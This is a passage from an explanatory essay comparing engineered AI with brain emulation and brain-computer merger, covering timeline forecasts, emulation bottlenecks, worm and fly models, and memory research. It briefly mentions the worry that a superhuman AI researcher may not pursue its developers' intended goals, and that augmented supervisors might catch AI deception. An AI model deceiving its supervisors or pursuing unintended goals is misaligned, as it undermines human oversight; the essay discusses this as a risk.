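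Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than they should have to. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

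The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. They predict a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would meet even strict definitions of human-level machine intelligence.

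They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. A more detailed model, in which better AI speeds up AI research, gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration.

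These methods are less independent than they look, because several use data from Anthropic or METR's study of it. The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November forecast, the chance of such a large acceleration by then was less than 4% in the group's most aggressive model.

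The group could easily be wrong by several years. But even if it is wrong by a decade, engineered AI would arrive before the dates usually predicted for human brain emulation.

Engineered AI's lead over the two human-based routes looks much smaller if AI researchers' older forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in a 2023 survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. A survey a year earlier gave 2060, and rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2023 respondents answered when the best models were about as capable as GPT-4, before most of the progress described above, so their date now looks much too late.

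### Forecasts for the other routes

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that if computing kept improving at its historical rate, a million dollars would buy enough computing power by 2019 to run a human brain as a network of spiking neurons. This proved too optimistic, as the Fudan simulation of 2024 needed chips worth far more than a million dollars and still ran much slower than a brain.

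Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to take the uncertainty into account. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. In each run, Sandberg drew four things:

- The level of biological detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. This sets the computing power required.
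- A budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future trend in computing power per dollar. Together these give the year when a project can afford the computer.
- A year within the following 30 when serious work on scanning begins, and the time it then takes to succeed, averaging about ten years.
- The time neuroscientists need to turn scans into working models, with a much wider spread because nobody knows how hard this is.

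An emulation needs all of these to be ready, so the last one sets the date:

arrival = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

If in one run computers become powerful enough in 2048, scanning works in 2042, and neuroscientists learn to interpret the scans in 2055, that run gives 2055, the latest of the three dates. Sandberg repeated this 100,000 times. In 20% of runs, computers never became cheap enough. Among the others, half gave a date before 2064, the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040.

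Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing comes last, people will get plenty of warning from emulations of smaller animals. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could produce a human emulation quite suddenly, on computers already powerful enough to run many copies.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2059. He thought it wrongly assumed that the cost of computing would soon stop falling. Sandberg later tried other data and curves, but they did not change his conclusions drastically. The bigger weakness, as he acknowledged, is that the results mostly combine his own guesses. Some of those guesses now look too pessimistic. Existing clusters could probably run the five-compartment neuron model, so if that model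 is detailed enough, only scanning and neuroscience remain as obstacles.

Schons's more recent estimates, in Asimov Press, give somewhat earlier dates. He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, a convincing mouse in the 2030s, and a human by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The mouse and human dates also depend on success with a small brain first. He expects the first human emulation to be of a generic human brain, not a particular person's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away.

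There are fewer forecasts for merger. Musk has mostly predicted how fast implants will transmit information. Kurzweil, merger's best-known advocate, does give a date for it, but about 16 years after he expects human-level AI.

| Forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | About 2029 |
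| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Merger of humans and computers | About 2045 |
| Schons, 2026 | Human brain emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human brain emulation | Median of 2064, if it ever arrives |

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom collected answers from about 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose more than one. About 29% chose whole brain emulation, and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Among people at conferences on general AI, 46% chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did. The list did not include merging brains with machines. The survey is mainly of historical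 interest now, because developers have since learned far more about what neural networks can do.

### Why engineered AI moved ahead

AI research gets far more money than brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That may be too low, as other estimates run to a few billion, depending on what counts as basic neuroscience. Only a small part of this money goes to emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide who work on it. Companies and governments now spend roughly $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development.

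AI developers also learn from their mistakes much faster than researchers on either human-based route. They can change a program, train a small model and see the result within hours or days, and they can run thousands of these experiments at once. According to Asimov Press, a project by Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus to record and then map the brain of a single young zebrafish began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million. The researchers needed hundreds of attempts to record about 70,000 neurons and then scan the same fish, and they were still correcting the traced neurons when the article appeared. Experiments on merging people with machines are even slower, since each may require brain surgery and years of follow-up.

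An AI system can also be useful before it reaches human level. Customers will pay for a model that writes half of a program correctly, and that revenue funds the next model. A model of half a brain might teach neuroscientists a great deal, but it can't do half of a person's job. Its developers also have to test it against a real brain, which is hard to record, whereas AI developers only have to check whether their system does the task.

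These delays do not apply to strict behavioural imitation, because it uses the same models as engineered AI. But training by reward can produce better answers than a person would have given, so developers have little reason to stop at imitation.

### How much would advanced AI speed up the other routes?

Supporters of emulation can reply that their forecasts assume humans will do the research. AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper, and AI that could do all of a neuroscientist's intellectual work might compress decades of research into a few years. Engineered AI would still come first, but emulation might follow soon after.

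Schons doubts that this would make the whole project fast. He argues in Asimov Press that emulation has dozens of steps that must happen in order, and that chemistry sets the pace of many of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, looks for the minimum time by assuming that a superintelligent AI does all the thinking instantly, leaving only physical work. It estimates that getting from advanced AI to a human emulation would still take about six months if everything works the first time, more realistically over a year, and possibly several years.

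| Physical step | What takes the time | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change | Growing neurons until their synapses work | 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Testing on mice | Scanning, modelling, finding errors and trying again | At least several months |
| Preparing a human brain | Slicing, gel treatment, expansion and staining | Several weeks |
| Imaging a human brain | The number of microscopes | A year with 16,000, or three months with 64,000 |

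The steps mostly have to happen in order. Scientists need some idea of how neurons change before they can make sense of a test on mice, and those tests have to succeed before anyone risks a human brain.

Learning how neurons change is the most uncertain step. Researchers would grow a human neuron in a dish, stimulate it, wait a set time, preserve it, and read its molecules. This kills the neuron, so each one provides a single measurement, for one stimulus and one delay. At $30 to $100 per neuron, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs.

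An AI could simulate the molecules in neurons instead of growing the neurons. Simulation currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement, but the AI might find much better methods, which could make this step much shorter.

Ingenuity can do less to speed up imaging. The project would divide the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Expanding a block takes around two days, so finishing in a year means expanding about 6,500 blocks at a time. Companies currently make only a few hundred suitable microscopes a year, and they would have to build factories before they could make far more.

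The essay also argues that even a superintelligence probably could not scan a living brain in enough detail, because light scatters in tissue and MRI signals become too weak at small scales. These obstacles are real, but any claim about what a superintelligence could not invent is very uncertain. Six months is best read as a minimum for methods people already know about.

A year's delay would matter less if emulations could do something AI couldn't, but for ordinary intellectual work they would be at a large disadvantage because they need far more chips. One emulation would need about 20,000 chips, enough to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. One forecast suggests the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. If so, 1% of them could run only about 50 emulated people.

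Advanced AI could help merger by designing better electrodes and decoders. It could not shorten long-term safety tests as easily, because showing that an implant lasts ten years in a person takes ten years. A person might also need months or years of practice to think together with a machine. Merger could become more valuable after engineered AI reaches human level, because the machine would be more capable, but it would no longer be the way to reach that level.

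### What a long pause would change

Lifland and colleagues want the leading companies to pause or greatly slow AI development, and they want an international agreement to follow. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. A pause could also give the human-based routes time to catch up.

A pause of two or three years at today's level of AI would be too short for emulation to arrive first. On Schons's optimistic dates, the pause would have to last about two decades. Funding emulation at close to the current level of AI spending could shorten this considerably, but the work on small animals would still have to come first. If the pause began later, when AI could already do most of the research, about a year might be enough. But pausing then would be risky, because people would have to keep using a very capable AI for research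 without making it more capable.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* includes a simple calculation of whether funding emulation now would help. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and early funding would make it ready Δ months sooner. The funding changes the outcome only if the pause collapses during those Δ months, and the chance of that is roughly

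h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h = 1/T, which means the pause lasts T months on average. It is then Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.72. The essay assumes that T is 12 months and that $100 million spent now would save only 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon redo most of the work. The chance is therefore at most 0.3 / (2.72 × 12), or about 0.9%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that advanced AI exists before the pause begins. Suppose instead that the pause starts now and that early funding would cut the time needed for emulation from 20 years to 15. If the pause lasts 20 years on average, the chance that it collapses between years 15 and 20 is about 10%. So money spent on emulation today could matter much more if the pause comes early. But governments would have to maintain the pause for a very long time, and many people doubt they could agree on one at all.

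The terms of the pause would matter too, because many proposals would limit how many advanced chips anyone can use together. An emulation might need 20,000 of them, so the agreement would need an exception for emulations and a way to check that nobody was using the exception to train AI.

### Should people hurry these routes for safety?

Some people want emulation or merger to arrive sooner because they think engineered AI is dangerous. David Dalrymple, for example, gave a talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines" at a workshop described in the Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023).

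Emulations are attractive mainly because they would start with human values. Developers of engineered AI have to give their systems good goals and then check that they succeeded. An accurate emulation of a kind and sensible person would already have that person's goals. Copies of trusted people could supervise AI systems or study how to make them safe. An emulated person might also gradually make themselves more intelligent, and so become a superintelligence that still cared about people. More modestly, researchers could study emulations to learn how human values work.

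These hopes require a very accurate copy. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, sleep loss impairs memory, and a single amino acid difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change could therefore have different values from the original person, or be unable to think clearly. Making it much more intelligent would be a far bigger change than any drug causes. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such a strange situation, with powers no human has ever had.

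Schons became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer, but he writes in Asimov Press that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing. The strongest objection is probably that people will make the most important decisions about advanced AI before emulations exist to help them, unless AI development is paused. Meanwhile, researchers can study human values by talking to living people, which is cheaper and doesn't require anyone's death.

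The safety argument for augmentation is that smarter people would be better at supervising AI. They might notice a flaw in a plan, or a deception, that an ordinary person would miss. Augmentation also starts with living people, so nobody has to prove that a copy is accurate. However, today's interfaces help people express decisions they have already made and don't help them make the better decisions that supervision requires. If AI can find the flaws and explain them on a screen, an implant may add little. Augmentation would help most where a supervisor could not follow even a good explanation, but no existing implant improves a person's ability to understand one.

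There is also an argument that emulation research does more harm than good. Neuroscientists will learn how parts of the brain work long before they can emulate a whole person. If they discover how the brain learns so efficiently, AI developers could use that immediately, without copying anything that makes people kind. The research would then hasten dangerous AI while safe emulation was still years away. At least one company, Flourish, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

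A project could try to avoid this by copying the brain without understanding it. But researchers would have to build and test small pieces first, and the same tools would let others study those pieces. If the researchers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, they might also get a system that was intelligent but no longer very human. Secrecy would help only if hundreds of people kept quiet for many years.

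The opposite view is that neuroscience now contributes so little to AI that emulation research would have a negligible effect on its progress. The essay on emulation and the AI transition estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This estimate is based partly on the history of AI, in which neuroscience inspired the first neural networks but engineering and mathematics produced most of the important advances of the past decade.

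Critics of emulation research can accept this history. They expect the danger to come later, when neuroscientists understand much more than they do today, and past discoveries are weak evidence about that. But they assume that AI developers will still need to learn from the brain by then. If engineered AI reaches human level in the next few years, emulation research will have had little time to do the harm its critics fear or the good its supporters hope for. Both matter much more if AI progress stalls or governments agree to a long pause. In that case, mapping the brain's wiring might be safer than working out how the brain learns, because AI developers could use much less of what a map alone reveals.

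## How much of a brain has to be copied

A map of the wiring may not be enough to emulate a brain. Whether existing computers could run an emulation depends largely on how much detail the model can leave out, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as an experimental question.

### The candidate levels of detail

The most hopeful view is that modellers need to know little beyond a brain's wiring, how strong each synapse is, and whether it excites or inhibits. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a memory resides in a group of neurons whose connections have strengthened because the neurons fired together. *What is memory?* (Poo et al., 2016) described a clear consensus that these strengthened synapses store memories.

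Others expect the shape of each neuron to matter. A dendritic branch can produce its own local electrical pulse, so a neuron with many branches may combine its inputs in ways that a model with one voltage per neuron can't capture. Two to five compartments per neuron may be enough, but a very detailed model could need hundreds.

Molecular details may also have to be copied. Synapses contain many types of receptor and ion channel, and *Off the beaten track* (Smythies, 2015) reviews three hypotheses in which long-term memory involves molecular changes beyond the strengthening of synapses. Brains also have gap junctions, which pass current directly between neurons, and glia, which are cells that surround and support neurons. Neuropeptides and hormones are chemical signals that can act far from the cells that release them.

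Having to measure molecules would be a much smaller problem than having to simulate them. A scanner might count the receptors at a synapse so that modellers could estimate its strength, which the model could then store as a single number. That would make scanning harder, but the emulation would need no more computing power to run. Molecules would add to the computing power needed only if their moment-to-moment behaviour affected thought in ways that no simpler formula could capture.

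### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, the map of connections between those neurons, in 1986 after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Forty years later, nobody has turned the map into a complete emulation, which looks like good evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain.

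There are other explanations, though. The map recorded which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another, and researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few worm neurons. Most worm neurons probably don't produce spikes, so standard spiking models don't suit them. The original map also combined data from several worms, and 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

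Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that provides stronger evidence against relying on wiring alone. Researchers used light to activate genetically modified neurons in the worm and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the connectome predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and some of them work within seconds. A model that copied only the wiring, even perfectly, would therefore get some of the worm's signals wrong. But worms seem to rely unusually heavily on signalling outside synapses, so wiring may explain more in other animals.

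BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, is among the most complete attempts to simulate the worm. It builds on an open project that began in 2011, whose overview paper, *OpenWorm*, treats the body's mechanics as a critical part of the model. In the earlier project, the simulated neurons moved the body but received no feedback from it. BAAIWorm adds that feedback. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control 96 muscles in a simulated body, which crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. When the modellers removed the synapses or gap junctions, activity across the network broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

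The neurons in BAAIWorm are very detailed, but the modellers had a computer estimate the properties of its synapses instead of reading them from a scan. The computer adjusted these properties until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms. A typical correlation was still off by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1, and many other settings might fit equally well. BAAIWorm is therefore good evidence that a detailed model can produce one worm behaviour, but weak evidence that the connectome determines that behaviour.

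Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds of activity, and extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. If 300 neurons require this much data, nobody will fit a model of a human brain from recordings alone, and most of the information will have to come from the brain's structure.

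### The fly

The best evidence that structure can do this comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons using the connectome of an adult female. They used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same electrical properties.

Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45, so it needs a push of 7 millivolts. Two equations describe how it gets there, with time in milliseconds:

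dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount if the other neuron is inhibitory. The input fades over about 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly and leaks away over about 20. Most of the input disappears before the voltage can fully respond, so it takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once to make a resting neuron fire. About 50 are enough if each keeps acting 100 times per second. After a spike, the voltage returns to −52 millivolts and the neuron cannot fire for 2.2 milliseconds.

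The researchers adjusted only one value, 0.275, to make the model work. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Everything else in the model came from the connectome, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier measurements and models.

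Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies. In one experiment they used light to activate 106 types of neuron and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 of them did. It missed 4 others. Its accuracy of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting no movement would have scored 87%, although that would have identified none of the 14 types that work.

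The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, or 84% without this experiment. Some of its successes were surprising. Experiments confirmed its prediction that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although earlier work suggested that they attract flies to low levels of salt. The strengths of the connections also mattered. When the researchers activated the sugar neurons, MN9 responded strongly in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths.

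Some of the model's mistakes probably come from features of the brain that it leaves out. All of its neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. In a living brain, that neuron might silence a second inhibitory neuron and so allow a third to fire. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which probably uses neuropeptides, a kind of signal the model lacks. Disabling a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

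This is strong evidence that simple, innate responses are based on wiring. But flies share these responses, so the model did not have to capture anything a particular fly had learned.

### The virtual fly

In March 2026, a video of a virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating drew millions of views. A co-founder of the startup Eon Systems had posted it, and the company's chief executive seemed to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The team, which includes Shiu, had connected existing models of a fly's brain and body in a loop:

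1. When the virtual fly touches food or collects dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how the rest of the neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Two of them control turning, another controls forward speed, and others start grooming. MN9 controls feeding.
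4. Controllers that already know how to imitate a fly's movements turn these signals into the motion of a body with 87 joints. Physics software works out what happens over the next 15 milliseconds, and the fly's new position changes what it senses.

The loop then starts again, about 67 times for each second of the fly's life.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model produces the walking. It argues that the controllers would turn even random signals into plausible steps, which hides any mistakes in the brain model. The virtual world also presents one task at a time, so the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation itself works on brain emulation and worries that exaggerated claims will discredit the field.

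The objection is right about walking. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, while Eon uses only a few, which it compares to a car's steering wheel and pedals. The brain model's part in feeding and grooming is better supported, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested both circuits against living flies, without a simulated body. The video adds little to that evidence. Eon could make the demonstration more informative by running the same virtual fly with shuffled connections. If the fly still found the food, the brain's wiring would be contributing nothing to the search.

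Eon acknowledges that its team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron affects the body. The video also shows activity from a separate model of the visual system, but Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Eon also says that hormones, plasticity and learning are largely missing, and that a 15-millisecond loop may be too slow for some behaviours. It adds that its results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

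A newer connectome could help replace the trained controllers. In September 2026, researchers published the wiring of a male fly's brain together with its ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) count more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections in *A connectomics milestone*, the most neurons in any brain map so far. Seven electron microscopes took a year to produce the images, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Modellers can now trace signals from the eyes to the legs and test whether the nerve cord's own wiring produces walking. If it does, Carboncopies' objection will be much weaker.

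The male connectome also gives researchers another fly to compare with the female ones. About 95% of the cells in the brain are common to both sexes. Differences in how these shared cells are wired will indicate how much individual flies vary, which researchers need to know before they can identify the differences caused by learning.

### The mouse

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project published the map in 2025. It includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had checked the axons of only about 1,700 neurons. The project also recorded neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, so researchers can study how a neuron's connections relate to its activity.

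Anyone who models a larger part of the mouse brain has to estimate most of the wiring. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily reports that the model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and represents the neurons' branches as well as their spikes. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections that combine data from many animals, so it represents mouse cortex in general rather than that of any one mouse.

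Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the Japanese researchers, believes such details matter. "God is in the details," he said. The simulation is evidence that computers can handle them on a large scale, but it can't show that a brain model needs them. If the model behaved differently from a mouse, the cause might be either a lack of detail or incorrect wiring.

The Blue Brain Project met a similar problem in its model of 4.2 million neurons from rat cortex. Without a connectome, its modellers placed synapses where the branches of neighbouring neurons came close together, then removed some to match the density in real tissue. The model reproduced several patterns of activity from living animals. Critics replied that its wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. Very different settings can also produce the same activity, so a match does not prove that the modellers found the right ones.

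A model can even predict neural activity without wiring data. In another 2025 project, researchers trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. It learned to predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, this is a simulation, because the network's internal connections need not match those in the mouse's brain.

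| Model | Neurons | Source of the connections | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | 136 | Connectome, with synapses fitted to recordings | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Fly (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | Connectome, with one adjustable number | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain) | 4.2 million | Rules about where branches meet | Some patterns of activity |
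| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | Nearly 10 million | Databases from many animals | Electrical activity, without a body |

The fly model is the only one in the table that takes nearly everything from a connectome, and its neurons are very simple. That is encouraging for emulation, but the model's synapses are also the most limited in the table.

### Frozen synapses

Synapse strengths in the fly model never change, so the model can react to sugar but cannot learn. If a bitter taste followed the same smell a thousand times, the model would still respond to the smell as it did the first time. Real flies learn to ignore repeated stimuli, and males learn to court less after females reject them.

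Frozen synapses would severely handicap a human emulation. It could not form lasting memories, so it could not learn a new job or carry out a long research project. It might even struggle to follow a conversation, because synapses normally strengthen and weaken over seconds as well as days.

The earlier formula for a brain, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), helps to explain what is missing. A scan records the state x at one moment, whereas the rules of learning are part of f. One widely used rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron fires t milliseconds before the neuron it connects to, the synapse between them strengthens by

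Δw = A × e^(−t/τ)

where A is the largest possible change and τ is typically tens of milliseconds. If the neurons fire in the opposite order, the synapse weakens. With τ at 20, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces about 61% of the largest change, and a gap of 60 produces only 5%.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that simple versions of this rule fail to capture how bursts of spikes and the rate at which neurons fire affect real synapses. Modellers can do better by considering several spikes together or by tracking the calcium that flows into the cell. But two rules could fit a scan equally well and still turn the same emulation into quite different people after a year of experience.

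Learning rules are hard to measure because imaging all of a brain's synapses in fine detail destroys the tissue. Researchers need to know a synapse's strength before and after an experience to see how it changed, but an electron microscope can provide only the second measurement. They can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but synapses differ between individuals even without training. Electrodes can measure synapses in living tissue, but only a few at a time. Lasting changes also involve long chains of molecular reactions over hours or days.

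Each brain has its own memories, but the rules by which its synapses change are probably much the same across a species. Researchers could therefore work out the rules in other brains and add them to the scan of the brain they want to emulate. In a step in this direction, researchers mapped part of the hindbrain of an elephantnose fish and combined the wiring with other information. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date, though it covers only one specialised circuit.

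The importance of glia and hormones is harder to judge. The fly model leaves both out and still predicts feeding and grooming, so simple responses probably don't depend on the details of either. Glia and hormones could matter much more for mood, motivation and learning over several days, which the model doesn't simulate.

### Do scans contain memories?

A scan of a preserved brain could recover memories only if they are stored in something more durable than continuous electrical activity. Long-term memories must be, because people keep them after operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

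Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called dendritic spines. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, cold makes these spines disappear from mature neurons, but they return in the same places when the tissue warms up. So something other than the spines themselves must store their locations.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists to test whether the consensus that Poo and colleagues described exists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Only 46% agreed that it is possible, even in principle, to read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain and its molecules, while 32% disagreed. Most respondents thought that reading a memory would require identifying and locating at least some individual molecules.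 The two majority views are compatible if the molecules matter mainly as indicators of synaptic strength.

The researchers also asked about brains preserved perfectly by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the method that combines a fixative with cooling to a glassy state.

| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
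| An emulation with the animal's memories, using recordings only from other animals | 40% |
| The same, with recordings from that animal before it died | 62% |

The first median falls between two clusters of answers, around 10% and 75%. The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many neuroscientists doubt that structure alone reveals how a brain works. If they are right, human emulation will be harder, because nobody can record all the neurons in a living person. Respondents' median date for a human emulation was around 2125, much later than people who work on emulation forecast.

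Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other invited neuroscientists replied, so the results may not represent the field. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it gave enthusiasts for preservation no special reason to take part. The medians are best read as a sign of deep disagreement, not as a measurement of the odds.

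### Tests that would settle it

Researchers can test a model by how well it predicts a brain's activity. In ZAPBench, a benchmark based on a young zebrafish, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next 30. Januszewski and Jain's team has also released a preliminary dataset with the activity and wiring of a single fish, which should let modellers compare predictions made with and without the connectome. If the real wiring barely improved the predictions, that would count against the hopeful view, although the modellers might just be using the wiring badly.

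Interfering with the brain is a stricter test, because a model that has only learned common patterns will often fail when something unusual happens. Researchers can silence or activate the same neuron in the model and the animal, then compare the results. A fly brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them, or two million, are connected by synapses. Testing only those pairs assumes that neurons without synapses between them hardly affect each other directly, which the worm experiment suggests isn't always true.

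Some scientists would judge a virtual animal by its behaviour, such as whether an artificial beaver can build a dam. Such a test measures ability well but is weak evidence of emulation, because clever controllers rather than the copied brain could produce the behaviour, as they do in Eon's fly. Carboncopies also wants evidence that the model's internal activity matches the real brain's and that the model has the memories of a particular animal.

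Predicting what an individual has learned would test this most directly. Researchers could train half the flies in a group to avoid one smell and half to avoid another, then scan their brains. Modellers who did not know how each fly had been trained would use the scans to predict which smell it had learned to avoid. With 20 flies, modellers who guessed would have a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. At the pace of the male connectome, imaging 20 whole nervous systems would take 140 microscope-years, but the regions that store memories of smells are much smaller.

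Flies also have individual habits that require no training. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and they keep the preference for days. Modellers could try to predict this preference from a scan as well.

The same scans could help modellers find out how much detail is needed. They could make their predictions first from the connections alone, then add synapse sizes, and then labels for particular molecules. If the predictions succeeded only with the labels, a human scan would need them too. If they failed even with the labels, either the scans would be missing something essential or the modellers would not yet know how to interpret them.

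To check the learning rules, researchers could train the emulated flies to recognize a new smell and compare how they learn with how living flies do. They could then repeat the experiment with mice that had learned different routes through a maze. Success with mice would be much better evidence that the method could work for people, because memory depends on similar brain structures in both.

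## Whether the human part of a merged system adds anything

Merger avoids the problem of how much of a brain to copy, because the living brain stays in place. But it only makes sense as a route to better thinking if the brain contributes something the machine lacks. Musk thinks people have a lot to contribute but are held back by how slowly they speak and type. His critics think people make decisions roughly as slowly as they speak, so a faster connection would transmit little more.

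### Ten bits per second

The critics' best evidence is a 2024 paper by Zheng and Meister. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* compiles measurements of how much information people handle in very different tasks, and puts the typical rate at about 10 bits per second.

The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. When someone types, it matters which key they press but not how hard. An expert types about 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English carries about one bit per character, so that is about 10 bits per second. Finger speed doesn't seem to limit this rate, because typists slow down drastically when they have to type random letters.

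Blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions can be used to measure perception with very little movement. The competitor studies a scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Solving it took only slightly longer than studying it, which suggests that slow hands were not the main obstacle.

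| Task | Bits per second |
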